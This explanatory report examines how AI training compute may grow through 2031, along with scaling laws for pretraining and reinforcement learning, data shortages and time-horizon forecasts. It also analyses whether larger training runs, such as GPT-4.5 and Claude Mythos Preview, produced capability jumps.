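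Once the leaders have most of the chips, their computing capacity can grow only about as fast as chip production. To keep it growing fourfold a year after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centers every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, it still expects progress to continue. Chips would keep improving, the number in use would keep growing even if spending stayed constant, and companies could still train new models on the chips they had. But computing power, the fastest-growing input to AI progress, would grow more slowly.

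### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get enough chips in one place can link several data centers. The simplest method is data parallelism. Pretraining processes data in large batches, and after each batch the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. With data parallelism, every site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The sites then combine their proposed adjustments and update their copies before starting the next batch. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across neighboring buildings, and NVIDIA tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model split between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

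Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with spare capacity. The sites would be connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. At 30 percent utilization, they could complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

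The main question is how long the sites would have to wait for one another. Each batch would take about five seconds to process. A signal travels through 4,800 kilometers of fiber in 24 milliseconds, but exchanging the adjustments for a model with 72 trillion parameters would take longer because there is so much data. Epoch AI calculated that the exchange would take about 220 milliseconds if each link had 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, the run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

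The practical difficulties are greater. A network of 23 sites has more parts that can fail, and the developer would need permits in many states. If someone invented a better training method that required more communication between chips, the developer would be unable to use it on this network. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can get power for and to link them only when they have no better option.

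Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, since each can generate attempts at tasks without constantly exchanging data with the others. OpenAI uses Stargate Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta, which together have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. If it could use all of both for one run, it would have more computing power than all of Colossus 2. The company with the largest single site therefore may not be the one that can train the largest model.

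### How long a run can usefully last

The other way to make up for a shortage of chips is to train for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a developer that commits its chips to a very long run is stuck with the methods and hardware it had at the start. A competitor that waits a few months can start with better ones and overtake it.

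A simple model shows where the limit lies. Suppose better algorithms make each operation count for three times as much every year, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing. Together, they make a given budget about four times as productive each year. For a run that has to end on a fixed date, an earlier start adds training time but means older methods and chips. The best length is:

1 / ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months

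Given the uncertainty in these growth rates, Epoch AI puts the limit on the length of a training run at about 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, leading runs would reach that limit around May 2027, although any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

The limit also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the best length for a training run would drop to under six months. Epoch AI and EPRI, an energy research institute, noted that many runs now exceed 100 days. They expected training times to grow only 10 to 20 percent a year through 2030, because developers want to act on new ideas sooner.

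### A projection to 2031

An independent AI hardware analyst has tried to combine total capacity, chip generations and competing uses into one projection, based on chip specifications, reported contracts and rumors. The projection covers only pretraining and assumes three months of training on 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization.

| Model released in | Company's total power at the end of the previous year | Power used for pretraining | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
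|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

From 2026 to 2028, pretraining compute grows 15-fold, or almost fourfold a year. From 2028 to 2031 it grows 11-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. Growth slows even though compute per watt rises about threefold in the second period, compared with about 1.5-fold in the first, because the power devoted to pretraining rises less than fourfold, compared with tenfold. Power rises less because the analyst expects each company's total capacity to grow much more slowly once it reaches 10 gigawatts.

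Chip generations matter because companies need their newest hardware to serve customers. To produce each small piece of text, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and a model spread over too many racks of chips becomes too slow to use. In 2024, this kept models smaller than developers wanted. NVIDIA's newer racks hold far more memory, and the analyst estimates that they will make it practical to serve a model of about 240 trillion parameters in 2028, compared with 10 trillion in 2026. Companies could still pretrain the 2028 model on older chips while the newest ones served customers. In the projection, computing for pretraining is the main limit on model size from then on, rather than memory. Developers may also run short of text to train on, which would affect how much they gain from such large runs.

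The projection for 2028 depends on linking sites, because it requires three gigawatts for one run and no site that Epoch AI expects to be running in 2028 comes close to that. It also assumes that companies will devote about 30 percent of their power to pretraining one model, more than the 22 percent that OpenAI's spending pattern implied for Anthropic. At 22 percent, the 2028 run would be about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The seven gigawatts projected for 2030 is within the range of 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch AI and EPRI forecast for the largest runs that year.

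All of these runs would be far larger than past ones, but the projection falls further behind the historical trend over time. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2028, three times the projected run. By mid-2031, the trend would be about 35 times the projection.

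## How much capability does ten times more training compute buy?

Ten times more pretraining compute removes about a third of the prediction error that further training can remove. Researchers have found roughly this figure in several sets of experiments since 2022. How much a smaller prediction error improves a model's ability to write software or do research is much harder to determine. Reinforcement learning, which takes a growing share of training compute, has its own pattern of returns.

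### The scaling law for pretraining

In pretraining, a model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, or loss, is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that really did come next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one formula to the losses of more than 400 models:

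L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict a writer's every word. A/N^a is the error from too small a model, and B/D^b is the error from too little data. Those two terms make up the reducible error.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C of roughly 6ND. For a fixed amount of compute, a larger model means less data. The reducible error is lowest when N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)), and it then shrinks as C^(−ab/(a+b)).

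The published exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, the best use of ten times more compute is to train a model 2.8 times larger on 3.5 times more data, which reduces the reducible error by 30 percent. A hundredfold increase, the usual step between GPT generations, halves it. A developer that used all the extra compute for a larger model could never remove more than 45 percent of the reducible error, because the data term would not change.

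This formula corrected an earlier one from 2020, which had led developers to build very large models and train them on little data. GPT-3 had only one or two training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now often train a smaller model on far more data because it costs less to run.

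Later work has changed the constants more than the overall result. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published constants don't fit Chinchilla's own data. If they had been the best fit, a mismatch that large would have had a probability below 10⁻³⁵. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula with both exponents at 0.353, which means ten times more compute reduces the reducible error by 33 percent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) arrived at a reducible error that shrinks as C^(−1/6), a 32 percent reduction for the same increase in compute.

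The formula is less reliable far outside the range of the experiments used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened between the models used for fitting and the models being predicted. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula had about six times the error of a newer law when both were extrapolated far from a restricted set of runs. With a fuller set of runs, the two did about equally well. This weakness matters because a 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 would use nearly 9,000 times Chinchilla's training compute.

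Better methods can also give a developer the equivalent of ten times more compute. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that, after nine months of work on its pretraining, its new methods could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. It based this estimate on a series of small models.

### From prediction error to useful work

A third of the reducible error is a small part of the total error. With the refitted constants, a model of Chinchilla's size has a loss of 2.02, of which 1.87 is irreducible. Ten times more compute lowers the loss to 1.97. This raises the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token from 13.2 percent to 13.9 percent. A perfect model would reach 15.4 percent.

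This small drop in loss is an average over every token in the data. A model gains little on tokens that are obvious or impossible to guess, but it could improve much more on the difficult tokens in between, and a proof or a program may depend on a few of those. The loss can also fall because the model has memorized more rare facts that few users need.

Capability rises even less smoothly with compute on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the task less than 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like a sudden leap on the whole task, followed by a plateau. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which weakens the effect. Still, a model's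 abilities can jump even when the scaling law is smooth, and the law doesn't predict which ones will.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on finding out how reinforcement learning pays off. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems and tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection. Its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

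share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. The possible gain is the difference between the model's starting success rate and the ceiling that rate approaches.

How much ten times more compute helps depends on where the model is on this curve. In one set of experiments, the best method had a steepness of about 2. At that steepness, a model trained with a tenth of C_mid gets 1 percent of the possible gain. Ten times more compute takes it to 50 percent, and another ten times takes it to 99 percent. After that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer can raise the ceiling.

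Several changes did raise the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent in one experiment, and longer solutions also helped. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller model using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. The curves were also predictable. One fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the longest run closely matched the results at 100,000.

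Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on AIME, a math competition. With 100 times more inference compute, which let the model think for longer, its score rose from about 20 to 80 percent. With 100 times more reinforcement learning compute, it rose only from 33 to 66 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so it takes roughly a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

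Ord then compared this with the GPT series. Earlier research suggests that 100 times more pretraining raises capability about as much as 1,000 times more inference. At the same conversion rate, a GPT-sized step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. This is probably because a model can learn from every token in pretraining, while in reinforcement learning it may learn only whether a long attempt succeeded. In an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimated that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pretraining.

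The poor returns mattered little while reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9 percent to the total. Once the two use equal amounts, as a chart from xAI suggested they did for Grok 4, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected more reinforcement learning to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which further gains would require large increases in total compute.

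Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but gives the 10,000-fold figure little weight. That figure rests on slopes from a few points on charts whose axes mostly had no numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. The method that Khatri and colleagues recommended had more than twice the slope of a common older one. Even if developers have to pay for longer thinking, the cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling by very roughly five to ten times a year.

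The record ECI score has kept rising by about 14 points a year since Ord's essay. This is weak evidence against Ord's estimate of the returns, because developers also pretrained larger models and improved their methods over that period. Ord's argument is strongest against the idea that a company could produce a GPT-sized jump just by running today's reinforcement learning on many more chips.

### Why pretraining still matters

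Reinforcement learning works better on a better pretrained model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this with chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of the two stages, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

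A larger pretraining run therefore both raises the model's starting point and makes later training more productive. But the best split of compute still shifted toward reinforcement learning as budgets grew. In the projections, reinforcement learning's share rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one with 680 million. A model with a billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematical text, showed the same relationship between pretraining and reinforcement learning. All of these runs were tiny, though. The largest chess pretraining run used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the outside guesses for the Mythos generation.

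Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new or just makes them use what they already know more reliably. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found evidence of both. They trained two models on math problems and counted how many test problems each could solve in one attempt, and how many in at least one of 1,024 attempts. Most often, models solved more problems in one attempt after training but fewer in 1,024, so they became more reliable on a narrower range of problems. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, one model's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

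The gains also don't carry over reliably to other subjects. The two models were trained on identical problems, but on many tasks outside mathematics one improved where the other got worse. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) similarly found that returns to scaling depend on how the pretrained model and the training problems fit together, not on total compute alone.

Returns are also harder to forecast outside the subject a model was trained on. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and then continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The curves predicted results well in mathematics but erratically in coding and planning. Early in a run, an S-shaped curve also looks almost the same as a straight line that never levels off. One of their two runs stayed close to the straight line and the other began to level off, so a developer may not know how close a model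 is to its ceiling until it has paid for the extra training.

### Running short of data

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a developer can always get more data. The hardware analyst whose projection to 2031 appears in the previous section assumes a supply of about 200 trillion tokens of usable text and other material. In that projection, a 2028 training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would ideally use 900 trillion tokens, about 4.5 times the supply. By 2031, the ideal amount would be 15 times the supply.

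The size of the shortage depends heavily on the kind of model. The analyst expects developers to build sparse models, which use about one in 30 of their parameters for each token. These models gain more capability from each operation, but they need about 240 tokens for every parameter in use. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same 2028 run would need about 260 trillion tokens, and there would be almost no shortage.

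Developers can make up part of the difference by training on the same data more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* showed that about four or five passes are almost as good as the same amount of new data, after which the benefit fades. The analyst would split the 2028 shortfall evenly between a model about twice the ideal size and about two passes through the data. Two passes are well within the range that worked, but the experiments used far smaller datasets. A dataset of 200 trillion tokens already contains many explanations of most common ideas, so a second pass may teach the model less.

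The loss formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute the data shortage would waste. If repeated tokens were as good as new ones, the analyst's compromise would waste about a fifth of the compute in the 2028 run. If repetition were useless, the shortage would waste about half. The analyst guesses about a third. For the 2031 run, the same calculation gives a loss of between half and nine-tenths. The data limit therefore reduces the value of the next large runs and could remove most of the value of the ones after that.

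There may be more data than the analyst assumes. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, including images, audio, video and repeated passes over the same data. It also thought synthetic data, which AI models write, could add substantially to this. A model that trains on its own unchecked writing can get worse, but in mathematics and programming a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning already works somewhat like this, and both methods are weaker in subjects without an automatic check.

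### A model of compute and time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, linked compute directly to the length of task a model can complete. METR's measure had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing also grew exponentially. They asked what would happen to the time horizon if the growth in computing slowed. Their model starts from two equations, given here with different letters to avoid a clash with the loss formula:

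H = F(M × C)

dM/dt ∝ M^(1−β) × X^λ

H is the time horizon, C is training compute and M is the efficiency gained from better algorithms, so M × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes research. X is the compute a company uses for experiments, λ sets how much research speeds up as X grows, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

The first equation implies that the time horizon grows at a rate of:

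growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of M)

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. Dividing the second equation by M shows that the growth rate of M is proportional to X^λ / M^β. If algorithms improve faster than the experiments can sustain, M^β outgrows X^λ and progress slows. If they improve more slowly, progress speeds up. Growth in M therefore settles at λ/β times the growth in X. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of R and D compute, the result is:

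growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R and D compute

R&D compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of R&D compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45 and took 0.95 for λ/β from earlier research on OpenAI. With those values, ten times more training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer if algorithms don't change. Ten times more R&D compute makes it nearly eight times longer, because the extra experiments also produce better algorithms.

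The researchers tested whether γ is constant using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. The researchers inferred most of the models' time horizons from benchmark scores, which gave 30 data points in all. Using the same slope for every combination of family and benchmark explained most of the variation within those groups, with an R² of 0.906. The R² rose to 0.949 after they corrected for models whose size and data were inefficiently balanced.

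The fit is good, but it covers only two families of models and tests only one part of the theory. It can't show that compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress. The gains leveled off slightly among the largest models, and a curve that allows for diminishing returns fit better, with an R² of 0.972.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown would delay the date when AI completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Delays are greater for longer tasks and higher success rates because a larger share of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

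### How the model has held up in 2026

Time horizons have since grown faster than the model implied. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 would have brought the record to just over 4 hours by February 2026. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even its lower end is above the trend, but the interval is so wide that it is hard to say by how much Claude Opus 4.6 beat it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also come from different companies, whose computing may have grown at different rates.

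A faster pace makes the 2033 date look late, though it doesn't disprove the link between compute and time horizons. One month of work is about 167 hours. A model starting from 66 hours would need fewer than two more doublings to reach that, and one starting from 5 hours would need about five. At the pace of 2026, AI could pass that point before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, and most of the four-year delay would disappear. We can't properly test the forecast that slower compute growth means slower progress until compute growth slows.

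The model also assumes that more labor can't make up for a shortage of computing in research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model. Halving the growth in computing then reduced the growth in time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. That version still leaves out AI systems that do research. If AI labor could replace experiments that need a lot of computing, progress could speed up despite slow growth in the supply of chips, and the model would no longer apply.

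Even so, its estimate of γ gives a rough size for the jump a developer could get by putting more of its existing chips into one run. Doubling the training compute would lengthen the time horizon by 37 percent, or about three months of progress at the 2019 to 2025 pace. Three months of progress on the ECI is less than 4 points, which is well within the ordinary scatter of record models. If a company like Anthropic went from using 22 percent of its chips for one run to using all of them, the run would be 4.5 times larger and the time horizon would double. That lead of about seven months, or 8 points on the ECI, would be large enough to show up as a jump.

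## Did earlier increases in scale produce jumps?

Since the start of 2025, developers have released at least three models that probably came from unusually large training runs: OpenAI's GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend, and outsiders can only guess at its training compute.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was close to a test of scaling up pretraining alone, because it was not a reasoning model. It probably used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. Earlier GPT generations had each used about a hundred times more compute than the last, so a tenfold increase should have given about half a generation of improvement. Many people in the industry were disappointed. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet,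 a smaller Anthropic model, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

GPT-4.5 may still have been about as good as the scaling law predicts. Ten times more pretraining compute removes only about a third of the reducible error, and by then people were comparing new models with o1 rather than GPT-4. The release is weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working, and better evidence that developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models.

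Epoch AI used round numbers to illustrate how much cheaper it is to scale up the later stages of training than pretraining. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the later stages, tripling the pretraining costs another $400 million. Tripling the later stages costs another $4 million and, with the methods behind reasoning models, improves performance at least as much. Epoch AI estimated that these methods let a developer cut pretraining by a factor of ten and get the same performance, which would reduce total spending from $202 million to $22 million.

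OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but reinforcement learning on a very large model is slow and expensive to test, and the company would have needed more training tasks than it had. Anthropic was ahead in coding, so OpenAI was in a hurry. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI therefore pushed reinforcement learning as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result as GPT-5. Although the final training run for its main model got smaller, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

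In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over that period, but the resulting models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat its competitors. Meanwhile, the record ECI score began to rise more than twice as fast as before.

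In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs, with GPT-6 using much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that the stages after pretraining would soon stop being a way to improve a model with little compute. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for these stages tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months. Epoch AI added that a shortage of good pretraining data or of training tasks could prevent the larger runs.

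GPT-6's training compute isn't public, so the prediction hasn't been checked. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, 4 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and about the trend line's value for late September 2026. If OpenAI did go back to much larger training runs, the resulting model was still about on trend.

### How large was the Mythos Preview jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and gave only a small group of partners access to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, introduced the AECI. On its AECI chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gain would have taken about six months instead of two, so Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the trend.

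Anthropic also measured how sharply the trend had bent. It fitted one straight line to its record-setting models up to a chosen breakpoint and another to the models after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this for three breakpoints, and the answers ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio | Length of the later period |
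|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | About 4.4 months |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | About 2 months |

Multiplying each later slope by its period gives almost the same rise in both results, about 11 points. With the break at Opus 4.5, the rise is spread over 4.4 months, which include an ordinary release, Opus 4.6. With the break at Opus 4.6, it all falls within two months. The ratio therefore depends mostly on how long a period the jump is averaged over. The steeper line also covers only two models, and any two points fit a straight line, so it provides very little evidence about the pace of later releases.

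The size of the jump in points depends less on the breakpoint. The fitted lines imply a somewhat larger rise than the 8 points on the chart, perhaps because the joined lines pass a little below Opus 4.6's actual score. With a rise of 11 points, Mythos Preview would have been six and a half months ahead of the trend instead of four.

Both figures are uncertain because most of the benchmarks in the AECI are too easy to measure Mythos Preview's ability precisely. Anthropic also acknowledged that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score. In June, it re-estimated all the scores and gave the best version of Mythos Preview 158.9, with a 95 percent interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, tried to convert the April scores to the public ECI scale and found a less impressive jump, though his conversion may contain errors.

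Some individual tests also show a jump. In one, where the model trains a four-legged robot by reinforcement learning, Opus 4.5 scored 19.5, Opus 4.6 21.0 and Mythos Preview 30.9. In another, the model writes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Opus 4.6 passed 66 percent of the hard checks, slightly fewer than Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview passed 77 percent. These are also Anthropic's own tests, but the jump in them doesn't depend on how the company combines benchmarks into an index.

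### Better research or a larger run?

Anthropic credited the gains to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. It would not publish the details because they were commercially sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suspected that Anthropic had scaled up or improved its pretraining. He guessed from the company's total computing supply that the model took around 10²⁷ FLOP. You had expected nobody to pretrain a model on that scale until 2027, so if Greenblatt is right, Anthropic reached it about a year early.

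The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic was arguing against the idea that AI had sped up its own development, and its interviews don't rule out a larger run. Making a very large run succeed also takes human research.

A rough calculation suggests that scale could explain part of the jump. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from there would give about 6.6 × 10²⁶ by April 2026. Outside guesses for the Mythos generation are 1.5 to 2 times that, at 1 to 1.3 × 10²⁷. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of the returns to training compute, the extra compute is worth two to three months of progress, compared with a lead of four to six and a half months. Both compute figures are guesses, so scale could account for anywhere from none to all of the lead.

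The next releases also fit an explanation based on size. Leaked information described Mythos Preview as the first of a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7. Both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were in line with the old trend. If a new method that works on any model had caused the jump, Anthropic would have had good reason to use it in those models too, unless it came too late for them. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored as high as the best Mythos model. By then Anthropic had either applied the Mythos methods to Opus or made Opus larger, and it has not said which.

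If Mythos Preview did come from a much larger run, it is still unclear why GPT-4.5 did so much worse. Reinforcement learning may be the difference. OpenAI had a large pretrained model in early 2025 but did not yet know how to do heavy reinforcement learning on a model of that size, so it built GPT-5 by doing heavy reinforcement learning on a smaller one. Anthropic had another year to learn how to combine the two. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, better pretrained models gained more from reinforcement learning. Scaling up both together could therefore improve a model more than the gains from each alone would suggest, though this remains a guess for models of this size.

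### Did the faster pace last?

Anthropic has released the same underlying model under two names since June 2026. Fable is the public version and has stronger safeguards, while Mythos is for approved organizations. The table covers the series through September. The old trend is the line through the record-setting models before Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | AECI score (95 percent interval) | Against the old trend | Robot test | Compiler test |
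|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 153 (April estimate) | Part of it | 21.0 | 66% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 158.9 (156.2–162.8) | Above | 30.9 | 77% |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | | On it | 24.7 | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | Above | 29.5 | 85% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | Above | 31.3 | 81% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | Above | | |

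Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points in two months, slightly less than the 2.7 expected at the old pace. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the old trend line had "simply shifted up." It argued that if Mythos Preview had started a self-reinforcing acceleration, the next model should have been even further above the old line, but Mythos 5 was about as far above it as Mythos Preview.

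This argument was weak in June. Twice the old pace would have added 5.4 points instead of 2.7, and the interval for Mythos 5, about 4 points either way, was too wide to tell the two paces apart. The September score is more informative, because twice the old pace since April would have brought Mythos 5.1 to about 172, above the top of its interval. Anthropic had called the picture "not conclusive" when Opus 5 came out, but with Mythos 5.1 it again saw no sign of further acceleration in the index.

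The point estimates even suggest that progress slowed over the summer. The score rose by only about 3 points between April and September, while the old pace would have added more than 6. Much of the lead may have disappeared by September, although the intervals are too wide to be sure. Anthropic also re-estimates the scores for each report, so small differences between releases may not be real.

METR's study of Anthropic's internal data supports the opposite conclusion. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A single jump of 5 to 9 points above the trend would make a year's progress 1.3 to 1.6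 times the usual amount, even if the pace were the same before and after. That is within METR's range but below its central estimate. METR also had data on unreleased models, which may have been improving faster than released ones.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Mythos 5.2 would need an AECI score of about 168 to keep up with the old pace from Mythos 5 onward. That is 6 points more than Mythos 5.1 had in September, so part of any large gain over Mythos 5.1 would be catching up to the old pace.

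The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows some very large gains. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, the score rose from 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 to 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, while the next-best model in the table, Claude Opus 5.5, got 21.3 percent. In a robotics simulation that Anthropic ran itself, the score rose from 27.6 to 64.9 percent. On most of the other benchmarks, Fable 5.2's lead over the best competing model is much smaller. It got 49.1 percent on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, compared with 45.5 for Opus 5.5 and 42.8 for GPT-6 Astra. On AutomationBench, which covers business tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher than Fable 5.2.

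The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had a similar impression. He wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that for most purposes Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5, and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranks it first of 74 models on its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That ranking doesn't show a jump, because a rising trend should produce a new record every couple of months. Fable 5.2 may be a jump in freelance work and robotics, but the evidence for a general jump is much weaker than it was for Mythos Preview.

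### Does the largest site produce the best model?

SpaceX, which now includes xAI, owns the largest AI data center. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in November 2026 that xAI's then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. This looks like evidence that a huge data center doesn't help much.

The comparison is misleading because SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, so the site provides computing to a competitor with better models. The share used for Grok 4.8, if any, is unknown. Colossus 2 also reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents only in June, so a long training run on most of its chips, followed by reinforcement learning, could easily have lasted into November.

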